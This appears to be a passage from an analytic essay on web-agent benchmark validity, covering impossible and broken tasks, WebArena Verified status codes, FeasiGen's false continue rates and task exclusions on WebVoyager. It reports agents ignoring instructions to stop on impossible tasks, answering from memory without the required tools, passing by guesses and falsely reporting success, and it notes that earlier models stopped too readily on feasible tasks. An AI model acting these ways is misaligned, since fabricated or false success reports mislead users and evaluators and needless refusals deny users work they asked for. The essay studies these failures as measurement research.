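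Benchmarks make the opposite error when they fail an agent for correctly reporting that a task is accidentally impossible. When location searches on WebArena's map stopped working, an agent that answered "N/A" to a request for an address could have been right about the site as it stood, but it would fail because the answer key still held an address. An agent that remembered the address from its training data would pass. Similarly, when a CAPTCHA blocks an agent on a live site, an honest report fails, while a lucky guess can pass. This scoring rewards invented answers, which deliberately impossible tasks are supposed to discourage.

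Wrongly marking a task "N/A" in the answer key causes similar trouble. In the WebArena task to buy the highest-rated product for under $20, the agent that bought a suitable product failed, but one that gave up immediately would have passed.

### Status codes in WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified*, a corrected version of the whole benchmark, replaces "N/A" with a set of status codes. The agent must end each run with a structured reply that gives the type of task (retrieving data, changing data or navigating to a page), a status and any data it retrieved. ServiceNow's *Agent Response Schema* defines one code for success and five for failure. The examples in this table are illustrations, not tasks from the benchmark:

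| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Nothing matches the request | The shop has no product with that name |
| Action not allowed | The platform doesn't support the action | The forum has no way to schedule a post |
| Permission denied | The agent lacks authorisation | An employee's account can't edit customer records |
| Data validation error | Input is missing or in the wrong format | A form needs a date that the user didn't give |
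| Unknown error | Something unexpected went wrong | The website doesn't load |

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* presents the status codes as an alternative to the catch-all answer. An empty reply no longer counts as a correct refusal because it has no status. An agent that always declines has to choose a code, and will be wrong whenever the request is impossible for a reason other than the one that code gives.

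The "unknown error" code is the most useful one for finding tasks that are impossible by accident. ServiceNow includes it partly to catch faults in the test environment, such as an unreachable website. An agent that reports such a fault presumably still fails a task whose expected status is "success", but evaluators can find these cases by searching for the code instead of reading every failed run.

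The codes don't show how thoroughly the agent searched. In ServiceNow's example of a "not found" reply, the agent explains that it checked all five pages of results. Evaluators use this explanation only for analysis and debugging, so an agent that checked one page could pass with the same code. Evaluators could detect this in the benchmark's record of network traffic, which lists the pages the browser requested.

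The boundaries between codes can also be unclear. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to delete someone else's review, and the page has no delete button. The agent may not be able to tell whether the shop lacks the feature or shows it only to administrators. If the checker accepts only one of the two codes, the task is underspecified, and an agent that correctly refuses can still fail.

### Making tasks impossible by removing tools

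Writing impossible requests by hand takes time, and the WebArena example shows that people can get them wrong. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced FeasiGen, which automatically turns feasible tasks into impossible ones. It works with agents that call tools, such as a payment service or a dictionary, from a fixed list.

Several models first attempt each task, and FeasiGen keeps only the successful runs. It then finds the tools that every one of those runs used and removes them. If T is the full list of tools and S₁ to Sₖ are the sets used in the successful runs, the critical tools C and the remaining tools T′ are

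C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ and T′ = T \ C.

For example, if every successful run called the payment service but only some called a currency converter, FeasiGen would remove the payment service and keep the converter.

Cheng and colleagues used runs by GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to make 1,036 impossible tasks from four existing datasets, including τ-bench, none of which tests web browsing. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. In eight of the 15 exceptions, another tool could do the job of the one that had been removed. One task, for instance, lost its dictionary but kept a search engine.

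This problem would be much worse on the open web, where an agent can often reach the same information by many routes. For this reason, the researchers limited the method to fixed sets of tools. A designer could try something similar on a self-hosted website by removing a page that every successful run visited, but would have to check that the information wasn't available elsewhere.

The researchers then tested nine models. The prompt told them to judge first whether the task was feasible and, if a necessary tool was missing, to reply with "STOP" and a short reason. It also told them not to replace missing tools with their own knowledge. The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which a model carried on anyway. These are averages over the four datasets:

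| Model | Original tasks completed | False continue rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

Even the best model kept working on almost a quarter of the impossible tasks, despite explicit instructions to stop. Continuing used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

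The two models that stopped most reliably also completed the fewest original tasks. They may also have stopped too readily on feasible tasks, as GPT-4 did in 2023, but the study's metrics don't separate this mistake from other failures on those tasks.

The same gap makes a striking result in the study hard to interpret. The false continue rate was 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B alone, but 2.6% when Qwen3.5-122B planned the task and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning helps because the planner has to work out which tools the task needs before execution begins. This explanation is plausible, but they tested these pairs only on impossible tasks. A planner that rejected every task would have a false continue rate of zero, so the pairs also need to be tested on feasible tasks.

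The paper also reports that models often completed the impossible tasks correctly, and suggests that they had memorised answers from public datasets. However, for every model and dataset, its count of correct completions is the same as its count of tasks on which the model carried on, so these counts don't show how many answers were right. In 91 of 100 such cases checked manually, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools, which at least shows that models often ignored the instruction not to rely on their own knowledge.

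### A score for each outcome

A benchmark that mixes feasible and impossible requests has four outcomes to score. These scores are defensible:

| | Agent attempts the task | Agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible request** | 1 if the result is correct, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| **Impossible request** | 0 | 1 if the agent gives the right reason, otherwise 0 |

The columns describe how the run ends, so an agent that tries a task, finds that the site lacks the necessary feature and says so counts as having declined. Evaluators shouldn't penalise the attempt unless it caused damage, since trying is often the only way to find out whether the task is possible.

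Both kinds of wrong decision score zero, but one can do more harm than the other. An agent that wrongly declines to book a flight leaves the user to do it, while one that falsely reports a booking could leave the user stranded. Evaluators could subtract points for false reports of success, but the size of the penalty would be arbitrary, and it is simpler to count those reports separately.

Cheng and colleagues combine feasible and impossible tasks in much the same way, but they give credit for stopping even if the agent's reason is wrong. An agent that always stops therefore gets credit for every impossible task. Their version of τ-bench has 107 impossible tasks and 165 original ones, so this agent would score 39.3%. All nine models scored lower than that on their own, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 37.1%.

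Requiring the right reason makes this strategy less effective, and scoring tasks in pairs would defeat it. Each FeasiGen task has a feasible original, so a benchmark could award a point only when an agent completes the original and declines the altered version. An agent that always declined would then score zero, as would one that never declined.

Benchmarks without such pairs can report success rates on feasible and impossible requests separately, alongside the score of an agent that always declines. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing results for trivial agents. Such results would have exposed the problem with τ-bench before anyone compared models on it.

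A task that has become impossible by accident starts in the top row of the table because its answer key was written for a feasible task. Once a reviewer confirms that nobody can complete it in that setup, evaluators can move it to the bottom row and rescore the stored runs. Agents that correctly reported the problem then gain a point, and any that passed by guessing lose one.

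## How broken tasks change success rates and comparisons

A reported success rate combines two pass rates, one for the sound tasks and one for the broken ones. Let u be the share of tasks that are broken, s the agent's pass rate on the sound tasks and f its pass rate on the broken ones. The reported rate S is

S = (1 − u)s + uf.

If 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken, an agent that completes 60 of the 80 sound tasks has a success rate of 75% on those tasks (s). If it also passes 2 of the 20 broken tasks, its pass rate on broken tasks (f) is 10% and its reported success rate is 62%.

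The formula only splits a sum in two, so it holds for any benchmark. The value of u is uncertain because reviewers disagree about which tasks are broken, and on live sites the set of broken tasks changes with the network and the date. The value of f is rarely zero because agents pass some broken tasks through luck, memory or a lenient judge.

### Ceilings, gaps and rankings

A perfect agent has an s of 100%, so its score is 1 − u + uf. If 20% of the tasks are broken and no agent passes them, the highest possible score is 80%. In that case, an agent that scores 76% has completed 95% of the sound tasks, although it appears to fail about one task in four.

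As agents improve, broken tasks also account for a larger share of their failures, equal to u(1 − f) / (1 − S). With u at 20% and f at zero, broken tasks cause 23% of the failures of an agent that scores 14%, but 80% of the failures of one that scores 75%. As a result, faults that had little effect in WebArena's first year are now important.

When two agents, A and B, attempt the same tasks, the gap between their scores is

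S_A − S_B = (1 − u)(s_A − s_B) + u(f_A − f_B).

If two agents pass broken tasks equally often, the gap between their overall success rates is 1 − u times the gap on sound tasks, where u is the share of tasks that are broken. For example, if 20% of tasks are broken and neither agent passes any of them, agents that complete 70% and 60% of the sound tasks score 56% and 48% overall. The better agent still ranks first, but its lead falls from 10 points to 8.

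Broken tasks shrink the gaps between models only modestly, so they are a poor explanation for nearly identical scores. Miyai and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored similarly on WebArena but reached 23.1%, 36.8% and 48.3% on their own benchmark, WebChoreArena. They attribute the similar WebArena scores to the difficulty of its tasks and to ambiguity. But if a fifth of the tasks are broken, a 25-point lead on the sound ones would still be a 20-point lead overall. The scores would be equal only if the weaker model passed every broken task and the stronger model passed none. The three models were probably about equally good at WebArena's sound tasks, which are easier than WebChoreArena's.

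Rankings can change only if u or f differs between the agents. Suppose again that 20% of the tasks are broken. Agent A completes 70% of the sound tasks and passes 10% of the broken ones, so it scores 58%. Agent B completes 62% of the sound tasks and passes 60% of the broken ones, so it scores 61.6%. At this value of u, a four-point advantage on broken tasks (f) makes up for a one-point disadvantage on sound tasks (s).

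Prompts are one source of such differences. OpenAI wrote a set of tips for its own agent's WebArena runs, and Miyai and colleagues reused them. One tip for the shopping site is to draft emails without sending them, which gives agents given this tip an advantage on the coupon email tasks.

In the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, incorrect code can pass because the tests miss some cases. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

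The value of u can also differ between agents run on different networks. Of Han's 100 tasks, 16 were on unreachable sites and 13 had bad answer keys. If those groups don't overlap, u is 29%. An agent that completes 75% of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 53% on Han's network and 65% on a network that reached all 16 sites.

### One agent scored with and without the broken tasks

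The best measurement of how broken tasks affect scores comes from Pham-Dinh and colleagues, who ran one agent on all of WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. They then recalculated its scores without the tasks they considered impossible, blocked or outdated. The agent was a variant of their main system, with a separately trained specialist for each group of skills.

They published the percentages and one of the counts, the 17 removed WebVoyager tasks that the judge had passed. The other counts follow from the percentages:

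| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 388 of 643 (60.3%) | 77 of 300 (25.7%) |
| Removed tasks | 17 of 107 (15.9%) | 4 of 20 (20.0%) |
| Remaining tasks | 371 of 536 (69.2%) | 73 of 280 (26.1%) |

Removing tasks raised the WebVoyager score by 8.9 points and the Online-Mind2Web score by 0.4. According to the formula, the rise is

s − S = u(s − f).

On WebVoyager, 16.6% of tasks were removed, and the agent's success rate was 53 percentage points higher on the remaining tasks than on the removed ones. On Online-Mind2Web, 6.7% of tasks were removed, and the difference was only 6 points.

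The difference in pass rates between removed and remaining tasks matters more than the share of tasks removed. If Pham-Dinh and colleagues had removed 16.6% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks and the pass rates had stayed the same, the score would have risen by only one point. The agent failed nearly three quarters of the remaining tasks, so failing most of the blocked ones barely lowered its score. An agent that completed 90% of the remaining tasks and 20% of the removed ones would have gained 4.7 points from dropping the 20 blocked tasks that were actually removed. A small change in a weak agent's score is therefore not evidence that a benchmark has few broken tasks.

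The judge may have accepted wrong answers on the removed tasks that passed, or some of those tasks may have been solvable. The second explanation is likely for Online-Mind2Web, because some of the removed sites, such as Drugs.com, blocked only some of the runs. For WebVoyager, the estimate of s changes little either way. If all 17 passes were correct and those tasks were counted, the agent would have completed 388 of 553 sound tasks, or 70.2% instead of 69.2%.

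The choice of task list makes a large difference to comparisons, however. On the 536 remaining WebVoyager tasks, a version of the system with a planner but no extra training scored 59.9%. This version and the specialist agent are 9.3 points apart on those tasks, but they would seem equally good if the 59.9% were compared with the specialist's 60.3% on the full benchmark. The training that Pham-Dinh and colleagues recommend added 5.6 points on the 536 tasks, less than the effect of changing the list. They warn readers not to compare their results with scores on the full benchmarks.

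### The 80% ceiling on WebArena

Miyai and colleagues reviewed the tasks that three agents had failed and estimated that scores on WebArena would "get stuck around 80%". Agents have since scored close enough to 80% to test that estimate.

The WebTactix system leads Steel.dev's leaderboard of published WebArena results with 74.3%. That figure leaves out 13 tasks that the project lists as "N/A", and including them lowers the score to 73.2%. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score for a browser agent from the Japanese company NEC. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the repaired tasks of WebArena Verified, where the publishing company's own largest model scored highest.

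| System | Score | Tasks and grading |
|---|---|---|
| cotomi Act | 75.7% | All 812 tasks, with a manual check of every verdict |
| WebTactix | 74.3% | 799 tasks, apparently uncorrected |
| NorthCUA-Pro | 73.9% | All 812 repaired tasks, with the official checkers |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | All 812 tasks, apparently uncorrected, with site-specific hints |

The leaderboard's entries for WebTactix and OpAgent don't mention corrected tasks, so both teams probably used the originals.

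None of these systems has passed 80% on the full benchmark, which is consistent with the estimate but only weakly supports it, because agents that still make mistakes would also score below 80% on a benchmark with no broken tasks. NorthCUA-Pro's result on WebArena Verified shows that such mistakes are still common. The agent failed about a quarter of the tasks there, although a perfect agent should score close to 100% if the repairs worked.

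There is also reason to think the ceiling is higher than 80%. If 19.6% of the 812 tasks were broken and nobody could pass them, WebTactix's 594 passes would all have come from about 653 sound tasks, a 91% success rate. Nine months later, NorthCUA-Pro reached 73.9% on the repaired set. WebTactix more likely passed a good number of the tasks that Miyai and colleagues classified as faulty, though this isn't proof because the systems and checkers differ.

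An agent that knows the expected answer format can still pass many of the 59 tasks that the review flagged for checker problems. If it passed all of them, only the 75 tasks with annotation errors would remain, and the highest achievable success rate would rise to 89%.

*WebNavigator* (2026) estimates that a smaller share of tasks is broken. The researchers examined the failed runs of an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributed 19.8% of them to annotation errors or unexpected website behaviour. These failures affected 7.3% of all WebArena tasks, which would limit the highest achievable success rate to about 93%. But the researchers counted a wrong output format as the agent's mistake, and they would have missed any faulty task that the agent passed. Excluding format problems, the two reviews' estimates differ by only about four percentage points.

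A reasonable ceiling is 80% for an agent that gets no help with answer formats, and perhaps about 90% for one with good instructions. Oyamada and colleagues gave their agent clarifications about formats, and three annotators corrected the checker's false passes and false failures. These steps removed much of what causes the 80% ceiling, so it doesn't apply to their score.

They also report 80.4% on the 179 tasks that people attempted in the original WebArena study. This is consistent with the estimate for the whole benchmark, because the 179 tasks seem to be easier. OpAgent scores 74.9% on them and 71.6% overall, and the other two systems with both scores, CUGA and SteP, also do better on the smaller set. The difference between the 80.4% score and the human score of 78.2% is four tasks.

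### False trends

If u changes over time, a score can change even when the agent stays the same. On a live benchmark, u rises as websites change. If an agent completes 80% of sound tasks and passes 10% of broken ones, its score falls by 3.5 percentage points a year when another 5% of the tasks break each year. Online-Mind2Web's maintenance log suggests a rate of about 20% a year, which would lower the score by about 14 points in the first year without repairs.

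This decay can hide progress. Suppose an agent completes 70% of sound tasks when 5% of the benchmark is broken, and its successor completes 80% of them when 25% is broken. If neither passes any broken tasks, the score drops from 66.5% to 60%.

Only faults that appear after the first measurement create a trend, because an error present from the start lowers every year's score. Among Han's 13 bad answer keys, some had gone out of date, while others used a different definition from the website, including one that mixed up global warming potential over 20 years and over 100 years. Han suggests storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, which would let an auditor tell the two kinds of error apart.

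Self-hosted benchmarks can also produce false trends. An agent that had completed 60% of WebArena's 128 map tasks could have lost up to 9.5 percentage points from its overall score when the map's location search stopped working.

When Gan and colleagues corrected the false failures they found in their WebArena-Lite audit, scores rose by 5.5 to 8.5 points, although the runs were the same. After the corrections, the written guidance they were testing added only 1.8 points with a 15-step limit and 3.6 points with a 25-step limit. If a team had published its agent's original score of 26.1% in one report and the corrected 34.6% in the next, readers could easily have thought the agent had improved.

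A similar problem affects the comparison between cotomi Act and OpAgent. Oyamada and colleagues compare cotomi Act's manually checked 75.7% with OpAgent's published 71.6%, and a change of grading alone could produce a four-point difference. But the comparison also favors OpAgent in one way, because it had hints about using each website and cotomi Act did not. Grading both agents' runs by the same rules would show how much of the lead is real.

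The formula can also show when a rise in scores is too large for broken tasks to explain all of it. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the best WebArena score on Steel.dev's leaderboard rose from 58.1% (OpenAI's Operator) to 73.2% (WebTactix, on all the tasks). If 19.6% of the tasks were broken and s hadn't changed, f would have had to rise by 77 percentage points to produce that increase. Better answer formats could explain at most about 9 of the 15 points, and only if Operator had failed all 59 tasks with checker problems and WebTactix had passed them all. At least some of the improvement must therefore be real, unless the teams changed the tasks or the grading.

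### When the distortion exceeds sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the many tasks its designers could have written, so another set of similar tasks would give a slightly different score. For n tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(S(1 − S) / n).

A 60.3% success rate on WebVoyager's 643 tasks has a margin of error of 3.8 points in either direction. The 8.9-point rise from removing tasks is more than twice that margin. On Online-Mind2Web, the margin is about 5 points, so the 0.4-point rise is negligible.

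The next table shows what share of tasks would have to be broken to lower a score by the margin of error, for agents that score 50% and 70%. It assumes that no agent passes a broken task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin at 50% | Broken share with equal effect | Margin at 70% | Broken share with equal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | ±7.6 points | 13% | ±7.0 points | 9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | ±5.7 points | 10% | ±5.2 points | 7% |
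| WebVoyager | 643 | ±3.9 points | 7% | ±3.5 points | 5% |
| WebArena | 812 | ±3.4 points | 6% | ±3.2 points | 4% |

The estimates of 17% for WebVoyager and 20% for WebArena are well above these thresholds. Adding more tasks of the same quality would reduce the margin of error but leave the distortion unchanged. If a fifth of 10,000 tasks were broken, the highest possible success rate would still be 80%.

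When two agents attempt the same tasks, a paired test can compare them more precisely. It uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. In the WebArena-Lite audit, with a 25-step limit, GPT-5.5 completed 20 tasks only with the written guidance and 14 only without it. The net gain of six tasks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). On WebVoyager's 536 remaining tasks, Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that a 3.7-point difference between two versions of their agent was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), while the 5.6-point gain from training was (p = 0.023, or 0.033 after correcting for several comparisons).

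A paired test ignores ties, so broken tasks that both agents fail make the reported gap smaller without making it less statistically significant. Tasks that agents pass by luck add some noise. If two agents each passed 15.9% of the 107 removed WebVoyager tasks independently, they would get different results on about 29 of them. Their numbers of lucky passes would typically differ by around five, which is less than one percentage point on the full benchmark.

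Published scores from different teams rarely allow a paired test, because that test requires the results for each task. Suppose two teams report WebVoyager scores of 60% and 65%, each on about 640 tasks. The margin of error for the difference is about 5.3 points, so chance could explain the gap. If only the second team left out broken tasks, that could also explain the whole gap, and the first team's agent might be the better one.

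## Leaving tasks out: the case of WebVoyager

Published WebVoyager scores come from different task lists. The benchmark's creators haven't actively maintained it, as Akkil and colleagues point out, so each team has had to decide what to do about tasks with hotel dates that have passed or products that Apple no longer sells. Every team started from the same 643 tasks, but one removed three and another removed 84.

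### Who removed what

Browser Use, Skyvern, Convergence, Kura, Magnitude and Alumnium all make browser agents. Google makes Project Mariner, and OpenAI makes Operator. Microsoft makes Fara-7B, the small agent without a drag action, and its researchers describe their task list in *Fara-7B* (2025).

| Agent or team | Tasks scored | Removed | Reported reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 640 | 3 | None reported | 82% |
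| Skyvern | 635 | 8 | Results no longer valid | 85.85% |
| Alumnium | Magnitude's 590 plus 20 | 33 | Restored 20 tasks that Magnitude had dropped | 98.5% |
| Kura | 602 | 41 | Invalid tasks and login problems | 87.0% |
| Fara-7B | 595 | 48 | Impossible and beyond repair | 73.5% |
| Magnitude | 590 | 53 | None reported | 93.9% |
| Surfer 2 | 590 | 53 | Magnitude's list, for comparability | 97.1% |
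| Browser Use | 588 | 55 | Outdated in ways that new dates can't fix | 89.1% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown | Unknown | "Obsolete" tasks | 83.5% |
| Operator | Unknown | Unknown | None reported | 87.0% |

The rows for Browser Use, Skyvern, Fara-7B and Surfer 2, along with Operator's score, come from the teams' own accounts. Akkil and colleagues compiled the details for Convergence and Project Mariner, and the scores for Kura and Alumnium come from Steel.dev's leaderboard. Zunic reports Browser Use's 89.1% as a result on 586 tasks, but removing 55 tasks from 643 leaves 588, the number Akkil and colleagues use.

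The reported reasons for leaving tasks out sound alike but cover different problems. Kura's include trouble with logins, which is unrelated to whether a task is out of date. Skyvern kept many flight and hotel tasks by updating their instructions and answers.

Google didn't publish the number of tasks it used for Project Mariner, but it did for a later model. According to *computer use eval additional info*, Google moved dates into the future and dropped tasks that were still infeasible, leaving 559. Some were infeasible because information was missing, such as the price of a purple iPhone 14 Plus. Google calls these changes "industry practice" but acknowledges that they make self-reported results difficult to compare, because teams run the benchmark at different times and exclude different tasks.

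Readers rarely see these differences when comparing scores. Steel.dev ranks 19 systems and advises readers to check the notes on each one, but in the March 2026 version only two notes give the number of tasks. Browser Use ranks sixth and Kura joint eighth, and nothing in the Browser Use row shows that it left out tasks.

Teams also leave out the task list when they quote other teams' scores. OpenAI's *computer using agent*, which announced the model behind Operator, has a table comparing the model's 87.0% with earlier results of 87.0% for the best web-browsing agent and 56.0% for the best general computer-use agent. Those earlier results match two entries on Steel.dev's leaderboard that both come from Kura's website. The 87.0% entry is Kura's own score on 602 tasks. The 56.0% entry is the score of Anthropic's agent on a sample of 50 of those tasks, so it has a margin of error of about 14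 points in either direction.

The comparison table in *WebSight* (2025) also mixes agents that ran on the full benchmark with agents that ran on filtered versions of it. The paper's own agent completed 68% of a 50-task subset that the paper attributes to Skyvern, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### How much the missing tasks could matter

A reader can't tell how an agent would have done on tasks that its team left out, but can work out the best and worst cases. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, a team removes r of them, and its agent passes p of the rest. With the removed tasks included, the score would lie between

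p / N and (p + r) / N.

Browser Use passed about 524 of 588 tasks, or 89.1%. Its score on all 643 tasks would have been between 81.5%, if it had failed all 55 removed tasks, and 90.0%, if it had passed them all.

The published 89.1% is near the top of this range. It would be an accurate estimate of the score on the full benchmark only if the agent could pass about 49 of the 55 removed tasks, and Browser Use considers all of those tasks impossible. It makes more sense as an estimate of the agent's success rate on solvable tasks, but only if the 55 removed tasks really are unsolvable.

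The same calculation works for every team with a known number of tasks and a published score:

| Agent or team | Approximate passes | Published score | All removed tasks failed | All removed tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 525 | 82% | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| Skyvern | 545 | 85.85% | 84.8% | 86.0% |
| Kura | 524 | 87.0% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| Browser Use | 524 | 89.1% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
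| Magnitude | 554 | 93.9% | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| Surfer 2 | 573 | 97.1% | 89.1% | 97.4% |

Convergence, Kura and Browser Use each passed about 525 tasks. Their published scores are 82%, 87% and 89%, and nearly all of that seven-point spread comes from dividing by different numbers of tasks.

This doesn't prove that the three agents were equally good. Browser Use's agent might have passed some of the tasks it never got credit for, and the teams also judged their runs differently. If anything, Convergence's 525 passes are better supported than Browser Use's, because Convergence manually checked every run after its automatic judge and so could catch false passes. Browser Use reviewed only failed and unknown runs, so its review could not catch them.

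Leaving out tasks can also change which of two agents ranks higher. Browser Use's published score is about three points higher than Skyvern's, but Skyvern passed about 21 more tasks. If Skyvern had failed all eight tasks it removed, Browser Use would have needed to pass about 21 of the 55 it removed to tie on the full benchmark.

These ranges cover only the effect of leaving tasks out. They don't account for wrong verdicts or for changes to the remaining tasks, such as new dates. *Surfer 2*, for example, uses Magnitude's list so that the two scores can be compared, and its agent leads by 3.2 points, or about 19 tasks. But the paper also moves the Google tasks to Bing and replaces the benchmark's single judge with a majority vote of three GPT-4o calls. It puts the error rate of language-model judges at 5–10%, which is larger than the lead.

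One agent's score on the full benchmark is known. The specialist agent that Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested passed 371 of the 536 tasks they kept, which means its full score had to be between 57.7% and 74.3%. It was 60.3%, near the bottom of that range, because the agent passed only 17 of the 107 removed tasks. If Browser Use's agent had passed its removed tasks at the same rate, it would have scored about 83% on the full benchmark. This estimate is rough because the two teams removed different tasks.

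### Impossible or merely difficult

Akkil and colleagues reviewed the 55 tasks that Browser Use had called impossible and concluded that many "were merely difficult rather than truly unachievable". If so, Browser Use left out tasks that its agent should have had to attempt, and 89.1% overstates the agent's success rate on solvable tasks.

Akkil and the other researchers don't report how many of the 55 tasks they consider solvable. If 27 were solvable and the agent failed them all, its success rate on solvable tasks would be 524 out of 615, or 85.2%. If all 55 were solvable and it failed them all, the rate would be 81.5%. An independent count would be useful because Akkil and most of the other researchers work at Emergence AI, which makes the competing agent Agent-E. Such a count is possible in principle because Browser Use published its list. However, trying the tasks today wouldn't show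 whether they were possible when Browser Use tested its agent.

A chocolate chip cookie recipe shows how easily a hard task can be mistaken for an impossible one. Zunic gives cookie recipes as an example of content that was no longer available. Skyvern's version of the benchmark also has a cookie task, which asked for a five-star recipe within a time limit until Skyvern lowered the requirement to 4.5 stars. Akkil and colleagues call the original considerably harder, because the agent often has to go through several pages of search results, but they don't call it impossible. If an agent gave up after the first page, its recording would look much the same whether the recipe was on page four or didn't exist.

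Alumnium's result suggests that Magnitude also removed solvable tasks. If Alumnium's agent scored 98.5% on 610 tasks, it failed about nine. Even if all nine were among the 20 restored tasks, the agent passed at least 11 that Magnitude had left out. However, Alumnium may have changed the tasks' dates or wording before running them, and the judge may have made mistakes.

### Why removing tasks after seeing the results raises the score

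Zunic doesn't say whether Browser Use drew up its list before or after running the agent. He mentions the outdated tasks among the caveats to the team's manual review of failed and unknown runs, which suggests that the team found at least some of them during that review. That would be a natural way to find them, but it raises the score even if nobody meant to favor the agent.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, all of them solvable, and passes 80. The team reads the 20 failed runs to see whether any of the tasks were impossible. The team is honest, but impossible tasks are hard to recognise, and it wrongly removes five of the 20. The agent has now passed 80 of the remaining 95 tasks, so its score rises from 80% to 84.2%.

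The reviewers' mistakes can't cancel out, because they review only tasks that the agent failed. If they had made mistakes at the same rate across all 100 tasks, they would have removed about 20 passed tasks and five failed ones, and the score would still be 80% (60 out of 75). So the bias comes from the choice of which tasks to review. Reading all 100 runs wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a reviewer who has just watched an agent complete a task is unlikely to call it impossible, so the reviewers need to judge the tasks without knowing the results.

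Genuinely impossible tasks cause a smaller bias of the same kind. The team reviews only tasks marked as failed, so if a lenient judge passes an impossible task, it stays on the list and counts as a success.

Weaker agents benefit more because they have more failures to remove. With the same error rate, the score of an agent that passes 60 of the 100 tasks would rise to 66.7%, a gain of 6.7 points instead of 4.2. So when each team removes tasks from its own results, the gap between a good agent's score and a poor one's shrinks.

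Chance also affects the results, because an agent may fail a task on one attempt and pass it on the next. Surfer 2 passed 69.6% of WebArena's tasks on a single attempt but passed 84.9% at least once in ten attempts, so it could sometimes do about half of the tasks it failed on a typical attempt. If a team removed some of those tasks after one bad run, that run's score would rise, but the agent would do no better on the remaining tasks in the next run.

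On WebVoyager, Surfer 2 failed about 17 of the 590 tasks on a single attempt, but passed every task at least once in ten attempts. If those verdicts are right, anyone who had judged any of the 17 tasks impossible from its failed run would have been wrong. But ten attempts also give the judge ten chances to pass a task by mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, an impossible task has a 65% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The perfect result is therefore weaker evidence that all 590 tasks are solvable than it appears.

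Browser Use's manual review raised its score by turning some failures into passes. Its list of impossible tasks raised the score further by removing other failures from the total. Zunic discloses both and says the reason for the review was that the benchmark's standard judge made too many errors.

### A rule based on sites and wording

Pham-Dinh and colleagues chose their tasks by a rule that doesn't depend on whether an agent passed. They fixed the list once and used it for every version of their agent. It has three steps:

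| Step | Tasks removed | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the tasks that Fara-7B's developers treated as impossible | 48 | 595 |
| Drop every Cambridge Dictionary task, because the site blocks the team's network | 43 | 552 |
| Drop tasks that the team had run with outdated wording | 16 | 536 |

The third step corrects an oversight. The team had run these 16 tasks with the original text from 2023 and 2024, although Fara-7B's task file has newer wording for them. They found the tasks by comparing the two sets of instructions, without considering the agent's performance. The tasks weren't necessarily unsolvable for other teams, and rerunning them with the new wording would have kept them in the benchmark.

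The second step does use the agents' runs, because the researchers learned from them that the site was blocking the agents. But they looked for reports of a bot check, not for failures, and then removed the whole site. If they had dropped only the blocked runs, any agent that triggers more checks on difficult tasks, for instance by loading more pages, would have had an advantage because it would have been scored on fewer difficult tasks.

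Leaving out the Cambridge Dictionary also removes some solvable tasks. A few of the team's runs on the site ended without any mention of a bot check, and Browser Use's agent scored 91% there from its own network. The exclusion removes 43 tasks, nearly 7% of the benchmark, and leaves no dictionary lookups.

Losing solvable tasks in this way makes the benchmark smaller and narrower, but it doesn't bias the score in the agent's favour as removing failures does. An agent that was especially good at dictionary lookups would score lower without them. This loss seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that anybody can check, provided that a few blocked sites don't make up most of the benchmark.

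The first step is the weakest. Pham-Dinh and colleagues took the 48 tasks from an existing list, and the only criterion given in *Fara-7B* is that the tasks are impossible and can't be salvaged. If Microsoft's researchers found some of them by reading failed runs, the resulting selection effect carries over to Pham-Dinh and colleagues' work. It would probably be smaller there, though, because the failed runs would have come from a different agent.

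Borrowing a list also makes it easier to compare agents. The developers of another agent, MolmoWeb, also use the 595 tasks, so several teams have results on the same set. A slightly imperfect shared list is more useful for comparison than a separate, carefully made list for each team.

The rule raised the specialist agent's score by 8.9 points, more than Browser Use could have gained from its 55 removals. The size of the increase doesn't show whether an exclusion was fair, because removing tasks that nobody can complete should raise the score, and removing a biased selection of tasks may raise it by less.

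### Operator's 87% and 68.6%

OpenAI reported 87.0% for Operator's model on WebVoyager. Akkil and colleagues later ran Operator on their own version of the benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, and it completed 68.6% of the 535 tasks. OpenAI's unknown exclusions are an obvious possible cause of the 18-point difference, but there are several others.

Leaving tasks out is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 68.6% and 87%. A score of 68.6% on the full 643 tasks would be about 441 passes. For 441 passes to make 87%, OpenAI would have had to remove about 136 tasks, all of which Operator failed, leaving about 507. All the known task lists are longer than that.

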